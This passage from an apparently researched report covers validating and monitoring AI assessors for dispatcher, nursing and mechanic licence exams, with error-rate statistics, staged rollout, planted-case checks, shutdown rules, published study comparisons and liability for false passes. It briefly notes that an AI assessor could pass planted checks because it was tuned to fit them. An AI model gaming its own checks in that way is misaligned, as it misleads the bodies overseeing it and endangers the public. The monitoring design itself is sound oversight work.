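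Past failures, resit candidates and trainees who are halfway through a course can all supply more weak performances. Staged performances can fill the remaining gaps. To test 29 flight instructors, *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation* used scripted flights recorded in a simulator, and compared the instructors' grades with each other and with a reference grade. An exam body can script its own cases in the same way:

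| Kind of case | Example | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failure | A dispatcher never asks where the patient is | Fail |
| Near-miss | A nurse glances at the wristband but doesn't compare it with the chart | Fail |
| Only just acceptable | A dispatcher gives correct CPR instructions in a halting voice | Pass or escalate |
| Unusual but correct | A mechanic uses a different approved way of wiring the screws | Pass or escalate |
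| Gaming | A nurse announces a check that she doesn't carry out | Fail or escalate |
| Poor evidence | A microphone cuts out during the address | Escalate |

Pairs of staged recordings that differ in one step are especially informative. For example, an experienced nurse can perform the same injection twice, once with the identity check and once without, keeping everything else as similar as possible. If the AI gives both recordings the same verdict, it isn't judging the check. The panel should judge staged recordings blind as well, because an actor's scripted mistake may not be visible, or may look more serious than intended.

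Staged mistakes tend to be more clear-cut than real ones, so the body should report results for real and staged cases separately. It also has to watch the mix of clear failures and near-misses in the test, because the mix affects the false-pass rate. If an AI passes 1% of clear failures and 30% of near-misses, its false-pass rate would be about 4% on a test with 270 clear failures and 30 near-misses. In use, the rate would be 15.5% if half of the real unfit candidates were near-misses.

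Accents, equipment and sites should vary independently. If most candidates with a strong accent took the exam at the one centre with old microphones, nobody could tell whether the accents or the microphones caused the assessor's errors. Having people with different accents read the same dispatch script on the same headset would separate the effect of accent from that of equipment.

Finally, the body should keep the test cases from anyone who writes the AI's instructions, adjusts its confidence or sets its thresholds. These people need other recordings, from different candidates and preferably different scenarios. Some of the test recordings should also come from candidates who knew that an AI would mark them. Williamson cites a warning that people are very likely to change how they take a test when they know this, so an assessor that does well on recordings made for human examiners may do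 worse in use.

### What to measure

Agreement is the share of candidates on whom the AI and the panel give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The false-fail rate, the counterpart of the false-pass rate, is the share of fit candidates whom the AI fails. Here are two imaginary assessors, each of which marks 950 fit and 50 unfit candidates:

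| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Fit candidates failed | 0 of 950 | 48 of 950 |
| Unfit candidates passed | 25 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Agreement | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| False-pass rate | 50% | 2% |
| False-fail rate | 0% | 5.1% |

Assessor A passes 975 people. By chance, it and the panel would both pass 0.95 × 0.975 = 92.6% of candidates and both fail 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.1%, which makes 92.75% chance agreement. Kappa is (0.975 − 0.9275) / (1 − 0.9275), or about 0.66, which counts as substantial on many published scales. A scores higher than B on both agreement and kappa, even though A passes half of the candidates who should fail and B passes only one in fifty of them.

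Kappa also changes with the mix of candidates. If A marked 500 fit and 500 unfit people with the same error rates, its kappa would be 0.50. A body that adds staged failures to its test shouldn't compare the resulting kappa with one from ordinary candidates. The false-pass rate doesn't change with the proportion of unfit candidates, provided they are of a similar kind.

The certifying body should publish the AI's false passes both as a share of all unfit candidates and as a share of those it decided on alone. If the AI assesses 300 unfit candidates, escalates 200 to examiners, fails 100 and passes none, it has made no false passes in 300 cases, but only 100 of those cases tested its ability to decide alone. The body should also publish the false-pass rate of the whole process, including the examiners' decisions on escalated cases.

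Mistakes by the panel can also distort the false-pass rate, particularly when few candidates are unfit. If the panel correctly fails all 50 unfit candidates but also wrongly fails 1% of the 950 fit ones, it will fail about 60 people, of whom 9 or 10 are fit. A perfect AI would pass those 9 or 10 and appear to have a false-pass rate of 16%. New examiners should therefore recheck every apparent false pass, with those recordings mixed among others on which the AI and the panel agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements can make the AI look better but never worse.

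### How many unfit performances are enough?

An AI that passes none of the unfit candidates in a test may still pass some later. If its true false-pass rate is p, the chance that it passes none of n independent unfit candidates is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". With no false passes among 300 unfit performances, the limit is about 1%. With none among 30, the exact formula gives 9.5%, so the AI might still pass nearly one in ten unfit candidates.

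*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that one should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, a finding of no false passes in an exam means little if the panel would not have noticed them.

One false pass among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. An AI with a true rate of 0.5%, which many bodies would accept, has only a 22% chance of judging 300 unfit performances without a false pass. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A body that requires zero false passes in 300 should expect to turn away some good assessors, or plan a larger test that allows a few errors.

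The 300 performances also have to be independent. If 30 actors each record ten failures, and the AI's errors on the same actor have a correlation of 0.3, the recordings provide only as much evidence as about 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 81 independent ones. The limit is then about 4% instead of 1%.

#### Small programmes

A dispatch programme with 60 candidates a year, of whom 5% are unfit, would take a century to assess 300 unfit candidates. Margolis and colleagues say that neither old nor new statistical methods work satisfactorily for small programmes. They quote an accreditation standard under which such programmes should describe how they show that their decisions are reasonable and fair, and comment that much work remains.

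A small programme can still share recordings and reference decisions with other bodies that use the same tasks and standard, and it can stage failures. It can also test the AI's judgement of each critical step separately, since a single recording may contain eight of them, though success on separate steps doesn't prove that the final verdict is right. Combining results over several years works only if the AI stays the same, which is unlikely.

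The best option for most small programmes is to give the AI less power. If a candidate passes only when an examiner has independently passed them, and the AI can only request a review by a second examiner, the AI can't cause a false pass by itself. It could still contribute to one if examiners became careless because they expected it to catch their mistakes.

### From a score to a licence

Even perfect agreement with examiners wouldn't prove that the exam keeps unsafe people out. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, treats validity as a chain of inferences, and Margolis and colleagues describe four of them. For a dispatcher, they are:

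1. **Scoring.** The marks reflect what the candidate did on the simulated calls.
2. **Generalisation.** The candidate would do about as well on other calls that the exam could have used.
3. **Extrapolation.** Someone who does well on simulated calls will do well on real ones.
4. **Decision.** The score justifies giving this person a licence.

Agreement with examiners mostly supports the first inference, and only in part. Williamson says that if agreement is the only evidence, a body can claim only that the AI predicts what an examiner would have given. The AI may do this for the wrong reasons, for example by relying on confidence because confident speakers usually know the protocol. The staged pairs help detect this, because the verdict should change when the critical step is missing but not when only the speaker's confidence is. Williamson adds that the quality of the human marks often limits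 how strong the case for the AI can be. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* makes the related point that in medical exams, differences between examiners at different sites weaken the scoring inference and therefore all the later ones.

How well scores generalise depends mainly on having enough tasks. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* combined 39 studies of practical medical exams and found an average reliability of 0.66 across stations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Exams with more stations were more reliable. In a short ultrasound exam for medical students, *A brief peer-assessed OSCE for evaluating undergraduate abdominal ultrasound training* attributed only 7% of the variation in scores to examiners, yet students' scores at one station did little to predict their scores at the other. An AI that copied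 those examiners perfectly would have the same weakness, so a video of a nurse giving one good injection would be weak evidence that she can give others well.

#### What later job performance can show

Extrapolation needs evidence from the job, and most of that evidence comes from studies of doctors. Margolis and colleagues cite a study in which heart attack patients treated by a certified internist or cardiologist had 19% lower mortality than those treated by an uncertified one. In another, patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on a certification exam had 17% higher odds of receiving diabetes care that followed guidelines than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. In Quebec, scores on licensing and certification exams were still related to the care doctors gave four to seven years later.

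These findings make it plausible that exam scores reflect something that matters to patients, though certified doctors may also work in better hospitals or see healthier patients. People who fail a licence exam never practise, so a licensing body can only compare those who passed comfortably with those who barely passed. The exams in these studies were not marked by an AI, so none of the studies is evidence for an AI assessor.

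A certifying body could track how the candidates its AI passed perform at work, but it would need many of them. If 2% of those who passed comfortably and 4% of those who passed narrowly made a serious error in their first year, a study would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Dispatch is the most promising of the three occupations for this, because centres record every call and already review some of them. But if the AI reviewing those calls has the same flaws as the assessor, the reviews won't reliably reveal them. If neither marks down leading questions, for example, dispatchers who ask them would pass the exam and then get good reviews at work. As Kane argues more generally, a correlation with another measure only creates the need to validate that measure too.

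### Launching in stages

After the tests, the AI should gain power slowly:

1. **Silent running.** The AI marks real candidates, but examiners make every decision and never see its results. This shows how often the cameras fail, how many cases the AI would escalate and whether the test results hold up. With 100 candidates a month and 5% unfit, a year yields only 60 unfit candidates. If the AI passes none, the upper limit on its false-pass rate is still about 5%, so staged cases remain necessary.
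2. **Second marker.** An examiner and the AI mark independently, which avoids automation bias, and a difference on a critical step or on the result goes to another examiner. The body should record who the disagreements affect, in case they fall mostly on one group.
3. **Limited decisions.** The AI decides alone only where the evidence is strongest, such as confident passes by first-time candidates on well-tested scenarios with standard equipment. Examiners decide everything else. The body then adds one scenario or one group of candidates at a time.

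A licensing body doesn't have to go on to the third stage. It may find that using AI as a second marker, which doesn't tire, meets most of its needs. Ofqual also sees promise in using AI to train human markers.

Before each stage, the body should write down what would justify the next one, for instance "no more than 2 false passes among 600 unfit performances, and no site with a false-fail rate above 8%". If it sets these limits after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose limits the AI has already met.

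### Checks after launch

#### Planted cases

The body can mix recordings with known verdicts into the AI's ordinary work and check how it judges them. With 20 recordings a month of candidates who should fail, there is an 88% chance of at least one false pass in a month if the AI's false-pass rate has risen to 10%, but only a 33% chance if it has risen to 2%. Planted recordings therefore catch a sudden failure quickly but are slow to reveal a gradual decline. They should include new recordings, since an AI could do well on old ones because someone adjusted it to fit them.

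The body can also run the same 100 recordings through the AI every morning. A sudden change in the verdicts suggests that something in the system has changed. Williamson cites a warning that companies may alter their models without notice. The body first has to learn how much the verdicts normally vary, so that it can recognise an unusual change.

Examiners also need to be checked with planted cases, because escalations and reference decisions depend on their judgment. Yeates and colleagues hope that schools will use shared videos routinely. When they built the videos into the exam day, 90% of the invited examiners marked them, compared with 63% when examiners had three weeks to mark them online. Marking them on the day added 40 minutes to each session.

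Random checks of real candidates should continue too, and the sample shouldn't depend on what the AI noticed. Ohio Administrative Code's *Quality Assurance (QA)/Quality Improvement (QI)* (2026) requires dispatch centres to review at least 2% of the calls in which the dispatcher gave, or should have given, instructions before help arrived, and to include every shift. Sampling only the calls with instructions would miss those where the dispatcher forgot to give them. For an exam, 2% may be far too few, since a body with 700 AI passes a month would check only 14 of them.

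#### Pass rates

A change in the pass rate is easy to notice but is a poor guide to false passes. Suppose 5% of candidates are unfit and the AI never fails a fit one. If the AI went from failing every unfit candidate to passing half of them, the pass rate would rise only from 95% to 97.5%. An alarm set to go off at three standard errors would need results from nearly 700 candidates to detect that rise. Pass-rate alarms are better at catching leaked scenarios, broken microphones and an AI that suddenly fails everyone.

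The number of candidates matters as much as the pass rate. An undated forum post, *FAA mandating minimum failure rates?*, appears to copy FAA guidance on supervising the examiners who test pilots. According to the post, inspectors should treat a pass rate above 90% differently for an examiner who has given very few tests than for a busy one. At a centre where 80% of candidates deserve to pass, all of a group of ten will pass about 11% of the time. If more than 90% of 200 candidates pass there, something has almost certainly changed, though it may only be the quality of the candidates.

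#### Results by group

If one group passes less often than another, the groups may differ in training, or the AI may be unfair to one of them. To tell these apart, the body has to compare the AI's verdicts with the panel's within each group. Williamson describes a simple version in which researchers average the difference between AI and human marks for each group, then repeat the comparison for candidates of similar ability. For a licence, false-fail and false-pass rates by group measure unfairness more directly.

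An AI assessor may still be able to infer a candidate's race or ethnicity after names are removed from the file. Williamson cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4o predicted the race or ethnicity of an essay's writer better than it predicted the essay's score. A voice on an emergency call probably reveals more than an essay does.

Small groups can show large differences by chance. If a body compares 20 groups at a 5% significance level, it has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when the AI treats everyone equally. When the body finds a difference, it should have the panel review more of that group's assessments and test the AI on staged recordings that vary only the suspected cause. Meanwhile, examiners can decide the cases in that group that the AI would fail.

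#### When something changes

How much of the validation the body has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What the body can reuse | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | Recordings and reference decisions | Run the full test again, examine every verdict that changed, and recalculate the confidence thresholds |
| New camera or microphone | Reference decisions on old recordings | Record staged performances on the old and new equipment at the same time |
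| New scenario | Results for the other scenarios, if nothing else changed | Stage new errors and get new reference decisions |
| Reworded requirement | Recordings | Have the panel judge that requirement again |
| New pass mark | Recordings and judgements on each requirement | Apply the new rule and count false passes and false fails again |

Testing a new model is therefore cheaper than testing a new scenario, because the panel's expensive work is already done. The contract should let the body keep an old version running until it has finished testing the new one. Small adjustments also need testing. Williamson cites a study in which lowering the setting that controls a model's randomness made the marks vary more for some models and some groups of students, for no clear reason.

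When the assessor is updated, it is important to check which verdicts changed, even if the totals stay the same. Two versions might each pass 3 of 300 unfit candidates, but the old one may have passed three who gave muddled handovers, and the new one three who gave the wrong drug. The test set also becomes a little less trustworthy each time it is reused, because developers tend to fix the errors it exposes and leave the others. Replacing a quarter of the recordings each year would limit this.

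### Deciding in advance when to stop

Once an exam depends on an AI, there will always be a reason to delay switching it off. The certifying body should therefore decide before launch what would make it stop using the AI, who can give the order, and what will happen to candidates while the AI is off.

The rules have to allow for chance. With 20 planted failures a month, an AI with an acceptable false-pass rate of 0.5% has about a 70% chance of passing at least one of them in a year. A rule that shut the AI down completely at the first false pass would therefore shut down most good assessors within a year, and staff would soon ignore it. At the acceptable rate, two or more false passes would occur in the same month in only about one year in eighteen. If the rate rose to 10%, the chance of two or more in any given month would be 61%.

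A reasonable set of rules might be:

- After one false pass on a planted case, the AI stops deciding that scenario alone until someone finds the cause.
- After two in a month, it stops passing anyone without an examiner.
- If verdicts on the fixed recordings change more than usual and nobody knows why, it stops deciding alone the same day.
- If a confirmed false pass involves a critical step, examiners review other recent passes on that step, whatever the statistics say.
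- If the body misses a scheduled check, the AI loses the power that the check was supposed to justify.

Stopping the AI also means reviewing its past decisions. If the last clean check was on 1 March and the failure appeared on 1 April, every candidate the AI passed in between is in doubt, and the body needs recordings good enough to mark again. Human examiners can cause the same problem. In 2015 the FAA ordered the re-examination of mechanics tested by one examiner, after a review of his test planning sheets suggested that his oral-test scoring may not have followed FAA standards. Reyes and Blanco describe the case in *Request to Withdraw Notice 8900.319*, which asked the agency to withdraw the order. Without the planning sheets, the FAA would have had little to review.

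These rules depend on still having enough human examiners. If a body assesses 1,000 candidates a month but has kept only enough examiners for 200, it will have no one to assess the other 800 when it switches off its AI. It should arrange in advance to borrow examiners from other bodies or to postpone bookings, and once a year it should run the exam for a week without the AI.

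## What comparisons with human examiners have found so far

Much of the evidence on how AI compares with expert examiners in practical exams comes from medical schools, which have been cautious about using AI. *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula*, a review of projects since 2022, found that in every project using AI for assessment, the AI was meant to support examiners rather than replace them. Few of the projects involved high-stakes exams.

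### Four skills judged from video

In June 2024, a Turkish medical school filmed 196 students performing one of four skills in an end-of-year exam. *Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?* (Tekin, Yurdal and colleagues, 2025) compared five sets of marks for each skill. One came from the examiner in the room, two from specialist doctors who watched the videos, and two from AI systems, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5. Each step earned 2 points if the student completed it, 1 if they did it hesitantly or incompletely, and 0 if they left it out.

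| Skill | Students | Maximum score | Average from people | Average from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection into a muscle | 43 | 30 | 25.3 | 28.2 |
| Tying a square knot | 58 | 18 | 10.4 | 16.1 |
| Basic life support | 47 | 20 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| Inserting a urinary catheter | 48 | 30 | 27.0 | 26.7 |

The AI systems were clearly more lenient than human examiners on injections and knots. On the other two skills, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, although according to the abstract, AI gave higher scores on all four.

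The knot results are the most worrying. ChatGPT gave all 58 students full marks for checking that the knot was tight, while each of the three human examiners gave an average of less than 1 point out of 2. ChatGPT's total scores also hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, compared with about 6 to 7 for the examiners. Because ChatGPT gave almost everyone the same high mark, it couldn't pick out the students who tied bad knots.

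Tekin and colleagues conclude that AI agreed with human examiners better on steps it could see than on steps it had to hear. Some of the injection results fit this. Students could earn credit for protecting the patient's privacy by saying they would, and the human examiners gave them between 0.5 and 0.8 points on average, while both AI systems gave about 1.9. But the largest gap of all was in knot tying, which is silent. The visible steps on which AI and human examiners gave similar scores, such as inserting the needle at a right angle, were often ones that nearly every student did correctly, so an AI that always awarded full marks would have matched the examiners there too. Silent handling therefore seems at least as hard for these systems to judge as speech.

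The human marks were an unreliable standard, since one doctor gave the catheter videos an average of 22.3 out of 30 and the other gave the same videos 29.6. The published table of catheter steps also includes two steps that belong to an injection, so the results for individual steps are doubtful. The researchers seem to have marked one student after another in the same chat, so earlier marks could have influenced later ones. They compared scores, not pass or fail verdicts, so the study gives no false-pass rate.

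### Missed steps and bad technique

In *Multimodal artificial intelligence assessment of simulated cardiac arrest performance*, Dion, Cardenas-Mancera and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI can detect when someone leaves out a step. They scripted six cardiac arrests, two done well and four with deliberate errors, and filmed doctors in Ottawa acting them out. Two instructors who had not seen the scripts judged 84 checklist steps and resolved disagreements by discussion. Gemini 1.5 Pro then marked each video six times.

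Gemini recognised 98% of the steps that the team leader performed, but it also credited 42% of the steps that the leader omitted. There were only 26 omitted steps, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 56%. If that 42% rate held for a critical step in a licence exam, about four in ten candidates whose only error was omitting that step would pass. The overall accuracy of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because an assessor that credited every step without watching would have scored 69%.

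How well Gemini detected errors depended heavily on the type of error. In all six runs, it caught a wrong dose of adrenaline and a leader who never assigned roles, both of which it could hear. It was much worse at timing, and noticed a late shock from the defibrillator in only two of six runs. In its written reasons, it sometimes mentioned a delay but gave credit anyway, or gave exact times for actions that nobody had taken. Nearly half of its wrong credits came with a stated confidence of 100%, so no confidence threshold would have sent them to an examiner. Dion and colleagues suggest putting explicit time limits in the checklist and asking the AI for time-stamped evidence. Asking for timestamps would help only if a person or another program checked them.

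The researchers who ran the test in May 2025 could find only one public model that accepted video with sound, Gemini 1.5 Pro. ChatGPT may therefore have marked the Turkish students' speech without receiving the audio.

Instructors also miss bad technique. Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o*, tested 110 members of the public in South Korea after a CPR class. Certified instructors marked them in person, and GPT-4o marked the videos. Sensors in the manikin recorded what the learners' hands did, which gave the researchers a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

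| What the sensors measured | Inadequate technique credited by instructors | Inadequate technique credited by GPT-4o | Adequate technique marked down by instructors | Adequate technique marked down by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position | 74% | 89% | 16% | 6% |
| Speed of compressions | 70% | 95% | 17% | 22% |
| Depth of compressions | 52% | 24% | 19% | 59% |
| Full release of the chest | 75% | 31% | 22% | 64% |

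The instructors gave credit for at least half of the inadequate performances on every measure. An AI that agreed with them perfectly would have made the same errors, but would have received a perfect score in a study that used their verdicts as the reference.

GPT-4o probably looks safer on depth and release because the researchers had revised its instructions to make it strict and conservative, not because it could detect either one. They also cite estimates that ChatGPT samples only one or two still frames per second of video. A rescuer pushes down up to twice a second, so catching the top and bottom of each compression takes at least four. A model that can't detect depth and has been instructed to be strict will fail good and bad performances alike. The average scores don't show this problem, since the instructors gave 9.6 out of 12 and GPT-4o gave 9.4.

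Park and colleagues propose using the AI as a second reader, with another review whenever an instructor credits a skill and the AI doesn't. By their figures, this would have sent 51 of the 110 learners for review over chest release alone. An exam body that owns such a manikin would do better to use its sensors to measure speed, depth and release. The AI could then judge steps such as switching on the defibrillator, where it agreed with the instructors in the room 92% of the time.

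AI systems that use sensors can still disagree with human examiners. At two student competitions in Nanjing, pairs of doctors and purpose-built AI systems marked the same performances. *Can artificial intelligence outperform experts in assessing clinical skills?* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports their agreement as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.92 for inserting a breathing tube, 0.40 for taking a patient's history and 0.20 for CPR. The breathing-tube and CPR systems both used sensors, but the CPR system also used a camera to measure the angle of the student's elbows. It gave one student no credit for compressions because the student's elbows bent too far, while the doctors gave partial credit, and the two scores differed by 44 points. Which score was right depends on what the standard says about bent elbows, so examiners should settle that before anyone builds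 the software.

In two history-taking cases, problems with recording the students' voices probably caused gaps of 70 and 32 points. Wang and Wang excluded these two cases and the CPR case, and report that this didn't change their main findings, but a licensing body has to make a decision about every candidate. The samples were also small, with 24 students each for the breathing tube and history-taking and 12 for CPR.

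### Marking what candidates say

An AI that works from a transcript avoids the problems of video, but it misses tone, pauses and everything the candidate does silently. At a Beijing teaching hospital, 92 medical students each questioned an AI that played a patient with a fever, diarrhoea or a cough. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared marks from DeepSeek-V3 with those of ten doctors who didn't see the AI's marks. The median scores were almost the same, at 93 and 94 out of 100. Agreement on individual students was only moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.51 overall, 0.54 for gathering information and 0.29 for communication.

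For 95% of students, the doctor's score would fall between about 5 points below the AI's and 7 points above it. If the same spread applied near a pass mark of 75, a candidate who scored 72 with the AI could easily have passed with a doctor.

Gao and colleagues' figures show that the AI became stricter relative to the doctors as scores fell, because the doctor's score minus the AI's score grew. The AI's lowest score was 77, while the doctors' lowest was 84. Yet the paper says that the AI was relatively generous to weaker students, which would be alarming in a licence exam. Agreement in the lowest-scoring quarter of students was 0.38. This is the closest these studies come to measuring accuracy around a pass mark, although those students probably weren't near failing.

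Newer models have not always agreed better with examiners. In January 2026, Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro mark 40 Japanese transcripts from 20 trainee doctors (*Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, 2026). On the six-point scale for patient interviews, a 5 meant that the trainee could work without direct supervision, and a 3 meant that gaps in the information could interfere with care. Two doctors who read the same transcripts gave an average of 5.2 across all the skills, compared with 3.7 from GPT and 4.1 from Gemini. The intraclass correlation with the doctors' agreed scores was 0.04 for GPT and 0.22 for Gemini.

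The models received the scale but no examples of how the doctors applied it, so they may have used a different standard for who needs supervision. Lowering the pass mark would correct for this if a model scored every candidate lower than the doctors did by the same amount, but not if it ranked the candidates in a different order.

The same university had earlier tested GPT-4 on 11 medical students (Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues, 2025, *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*). GPT-4 graded physical examination, clinical reasoning and patient notes too generously. The two studies had different participants, so they don't isolate the effect of the newer models. But a certifying body that had corrected for GPT-4's leniency would have been badly wrong to apply the same correction to GPT-5.2.

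The most relevant result for nursing comes from northern Thailand. *Development and Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Answer Assessment (4A)* describes a program that turns nursing students' spoken answers about three cases into text. ChatGPT-4o then compares each answer with a model answer and accepts it if the two overlap by at least 60%. In a sample of 52 students, the intraclass correlation between the program and two human experts was 0.89, compared with 0.97 between the experts. Among another 138 students, each extra point out of 38 was associated with about 12% higher odds of passing the national nursing exam.

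The figures are encouraging, but the 52 students were among the 170 whose recordings the researchers had used to tune the speech recognition, so new voices might give worse results. The 60% rule is also unsafe for critical steps, because an answer could match most of the model answer and still leave out the sign that the mother is bleeding. The students only described care, so the study can't show whether an AI would notice a nurse skipping the wristband check. The researchers suggest that regional dialects may have lowered the program's agreement with the experts. Speakers of those dialects are an obvious group to test separately, since these studies offer little evidence on how errors differ between groups of candidates.

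AI was too generous when grading knots, injections and omitted steps in a cardiac arrest, and stricter than people when grading the Japanese transcripts and the histories in Nanjing. GPT-4o was both lenient and strict in a single CPR test. These results don't support a general belief that AI is lenient. Whether it is lenient or strict depends on the model, its instructions, the task and the people it is compared with, so each exam body has to measure it.

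### How much the studies can tell a licensing body

Even if a study finds good agreement between an AI and human examiners, it is weak evidence for using the AI in licensing if hardly anyone in the study deserved to fail, or if the examiners knew the AI's marks.

| Study | Enough weak performances? | Were the examiners blind? | Were the cases new to the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tekin and colleagues | Unclear, because the study applied no pass mark | Not stated for those who watched the videos | Yes, but earlier marks may have stayed in the chat |
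| Dion and colleagues | Only 26 omitted steps, all acted | Yes, to the scripts | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | Yes for single skills, with 27 to 65 inadequate performances on each | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and Wang | Probably not, since the students had entered a competition | Yes, they didn't know about the comparison | Not stated |
| Gao and colleagues | No, the lowest score from a doctor was 84 out of 100 | Yes | Yes |
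| Hirosawa and colleagues | Probably not, given an average of 5.2 out of 6 | Yes, to how each trainee had practised | Yes, and the models saw no marked examples |

Even 65 inadequate performances are far fewer than the about 300 needed to show a false-pass rate below 1%. Park and colleagues measured errors on single skills, not on the decision to pass someone.

No candidate's licence depended on the results of these studies. The Turkish exam counted towards passing the year, but only through the live examiner's marks. The studies also didn't test what happens when candidates try to fool the AI. ACTA, the system for marking short medical answers, was almost perfect on honest answers but still accepted many lists of guesses, so good results with honest students are little evidence that an AI can handle candidates who try to fool it.

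Newer models have since replaced the general-purpose ones in these studies, so the error rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are poor estimates of how a current model would perform. Dion and colleagues note that their model is no longer available and that they didn't record its version, so nobody can repeat their test exactly. A model that takes in sound and more frames per second may well judge timing and speech much better, but it still couldn't see a needle behind a student's hand. A better model also wouldn't resolve examiners' disagreements about a catheter or make up for the lack of failing candidates in the studies.

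The studies also barely cover two of the three occupations. LogiDebrief did well against Nashville's quality reviewers, but it was tested on calls that were handled by working dispatchers or simulated from scripts, not on calls handled by licence candidates. Students in the Beijing study had to ask questions aloud and act on the answers, as dispatchers do, but a student with 15 minutes to ask about a cough is under much less pressure than a dispatcher whose caller is screaming.

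None of these medical and nursing studies tested aircraft maintenance, pilot assessment or aviation English, and their results shouldn't replace evidence from those exams. The knot result doesn't predict how well an AI would assess safety wire, even though both tasks involve working a strand by hand. The Turkish examiners judged hand movements, most of which leave no trace, whereas safety wire stays on the bolts, where an examiner can photograph it and pull on it. An AI could do better or worse on the wire than on the knot. Likewise, 0.92 agreement on breathing tubes doesn't show that an AI can judge a bolted joint using data from a logging wrench and a camera.

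### Is a consistent assessor a better one?

A candidate's result often depends on who the examiner is, though it shouldn't. In Beijing, the median score was 87 for one doctor's students and 95 for another's. Differences between doctors accounted for 37% of the variation that neither the AI's score nor the case explained. In Nanjing, by contrast, the AI systems gave identical scores when Wang and Wang ran them again on the same data the next day.

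AI can also make fewer mistakes than people on narrow tasks. *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* (Kubota, Nishimura and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT wrongly scored 1% of 14,280 checklist entries for students' written notes, while the people trained to play the patients got 7.2% wrong. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, an AI examiner agreed with clinicians slightly more (an average kappa of 0.39) than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.33). However, the candidate in that study was another AI, and the AI examiner had trouble when a performance deserved a stricter mark.

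An assessor can be consistent and still be wrong. The CPR system in Nanjing reproduced its scores perfectly, but they barely agreed with the doctors' scores. ChatGPT was most consistent when scoring whether the 58 Turkish students had checked their knots, and it credited all of them with doing so.

Suppose a nursing exam has ten critical steps, and each unfit candidate omits one of them, with the omissions spread evenly. Ten examiners each overlook a different step. A candidate who omits the wristband check passes only if she gets the examiner who overlooks it, so her chance is one in ten. If an AI that overlooks only the wristband check replaces the examiners, the false-pass rate is still 10%, but everyone who omits that check passes, at every test centre. A ward could then end up with several nurses who all skip the check, and none of them would notice when a colleague did the same.

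The best argument for the AI is that a consistent error is much easier to correct than ten examiners' different blind spots. A pair of staged recordings would expose the error, and one change to the system might fix it for all later candidates. The certifying body could also re-mark old recordings to find the people the AI had wrongly passed. But the body has these advantages only if it stages such recordings and keeps the old ones.

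General-purpose models aren't always consistent either. In Ottawa, Gemini's agreement with the instructors ranged from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.86, depending on who ran it and its randomness setting. Setting the randomness to zero didn't make it better at catching omissions.

If an examiner and the AI marked independently and candidates had to pass both, the false-pass rate in the example could fall from 10% to 1%. The AI would fail everyone who should fail except those who omit the wristband check, and nine in ten of those would have an examiner who notices. This assumes that the AI and the examiners overlook different things. In the Korean test, when learners pushed at the wrong speed, the instructors gave credit 70% of the time and GPT-4o 95% of the time, so a second marker would have caught few of their mistakes.

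## Who answers for a false pass

Suppose a candidate mechanic has to check a landing-gear fitting for cracks with dye penetrant, a coloured liquid that seeps into cracks and then bleeds back out to reveal them. Under the instructions, he must leave the dye on for ten minutes, but he wipes it off after two, too soon for it to get into a fine crack. The AI assessor gives him credit for the inspection, a critical step, because it sees him apply the dye, wipe the part and study it. An examiner signs the result without opening the recording, and the licensing authority issues a licence.

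Fourteen months later, the mechanic checks a real fitting the same way and misses a crack. The landing gear collapses, damaging the aircraft and breaking a passenger's wrist. The aircraft's owner and the passenger both want compensation, and nobody knows how many other licensed mechanics wait only two minutes.

### What each party controlled

To win a negligence case in most common-law countries, claimants must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused their loss. The details vary by country and by US state, so a licensing body needs local legal advice. In outline, the possible defendants are:

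| Party | What they controlled | What a claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Who did the inspection and who checked it | The mechanic did careless work on the job |
| Mechanic (the former candidate) | How long he left the dye on, and whether he took on work he couldn't do | A competent mechanic would have waited ten minutes |
| Examiner who signed | Whether to watch the recording | A careful examiner would have failed him, and owed a duty to people he would never meet |
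| Exam body | The choice of AI, its testing, its thresholds and later checks | Reasonable testing or monitoring would have exposed the flaw |
| System vendor | The software, its instructions and the claims about its accuracy | The software was defective, or the claims were misleading, and this led to the pass |
| Model developer | The underlying model and its updates | The fault lay in the model and not in how the vendor used it |
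| Licensing authority | The rules, the approval of the exam body and the licence itself | It broke a duty that the law allows people to sue over |

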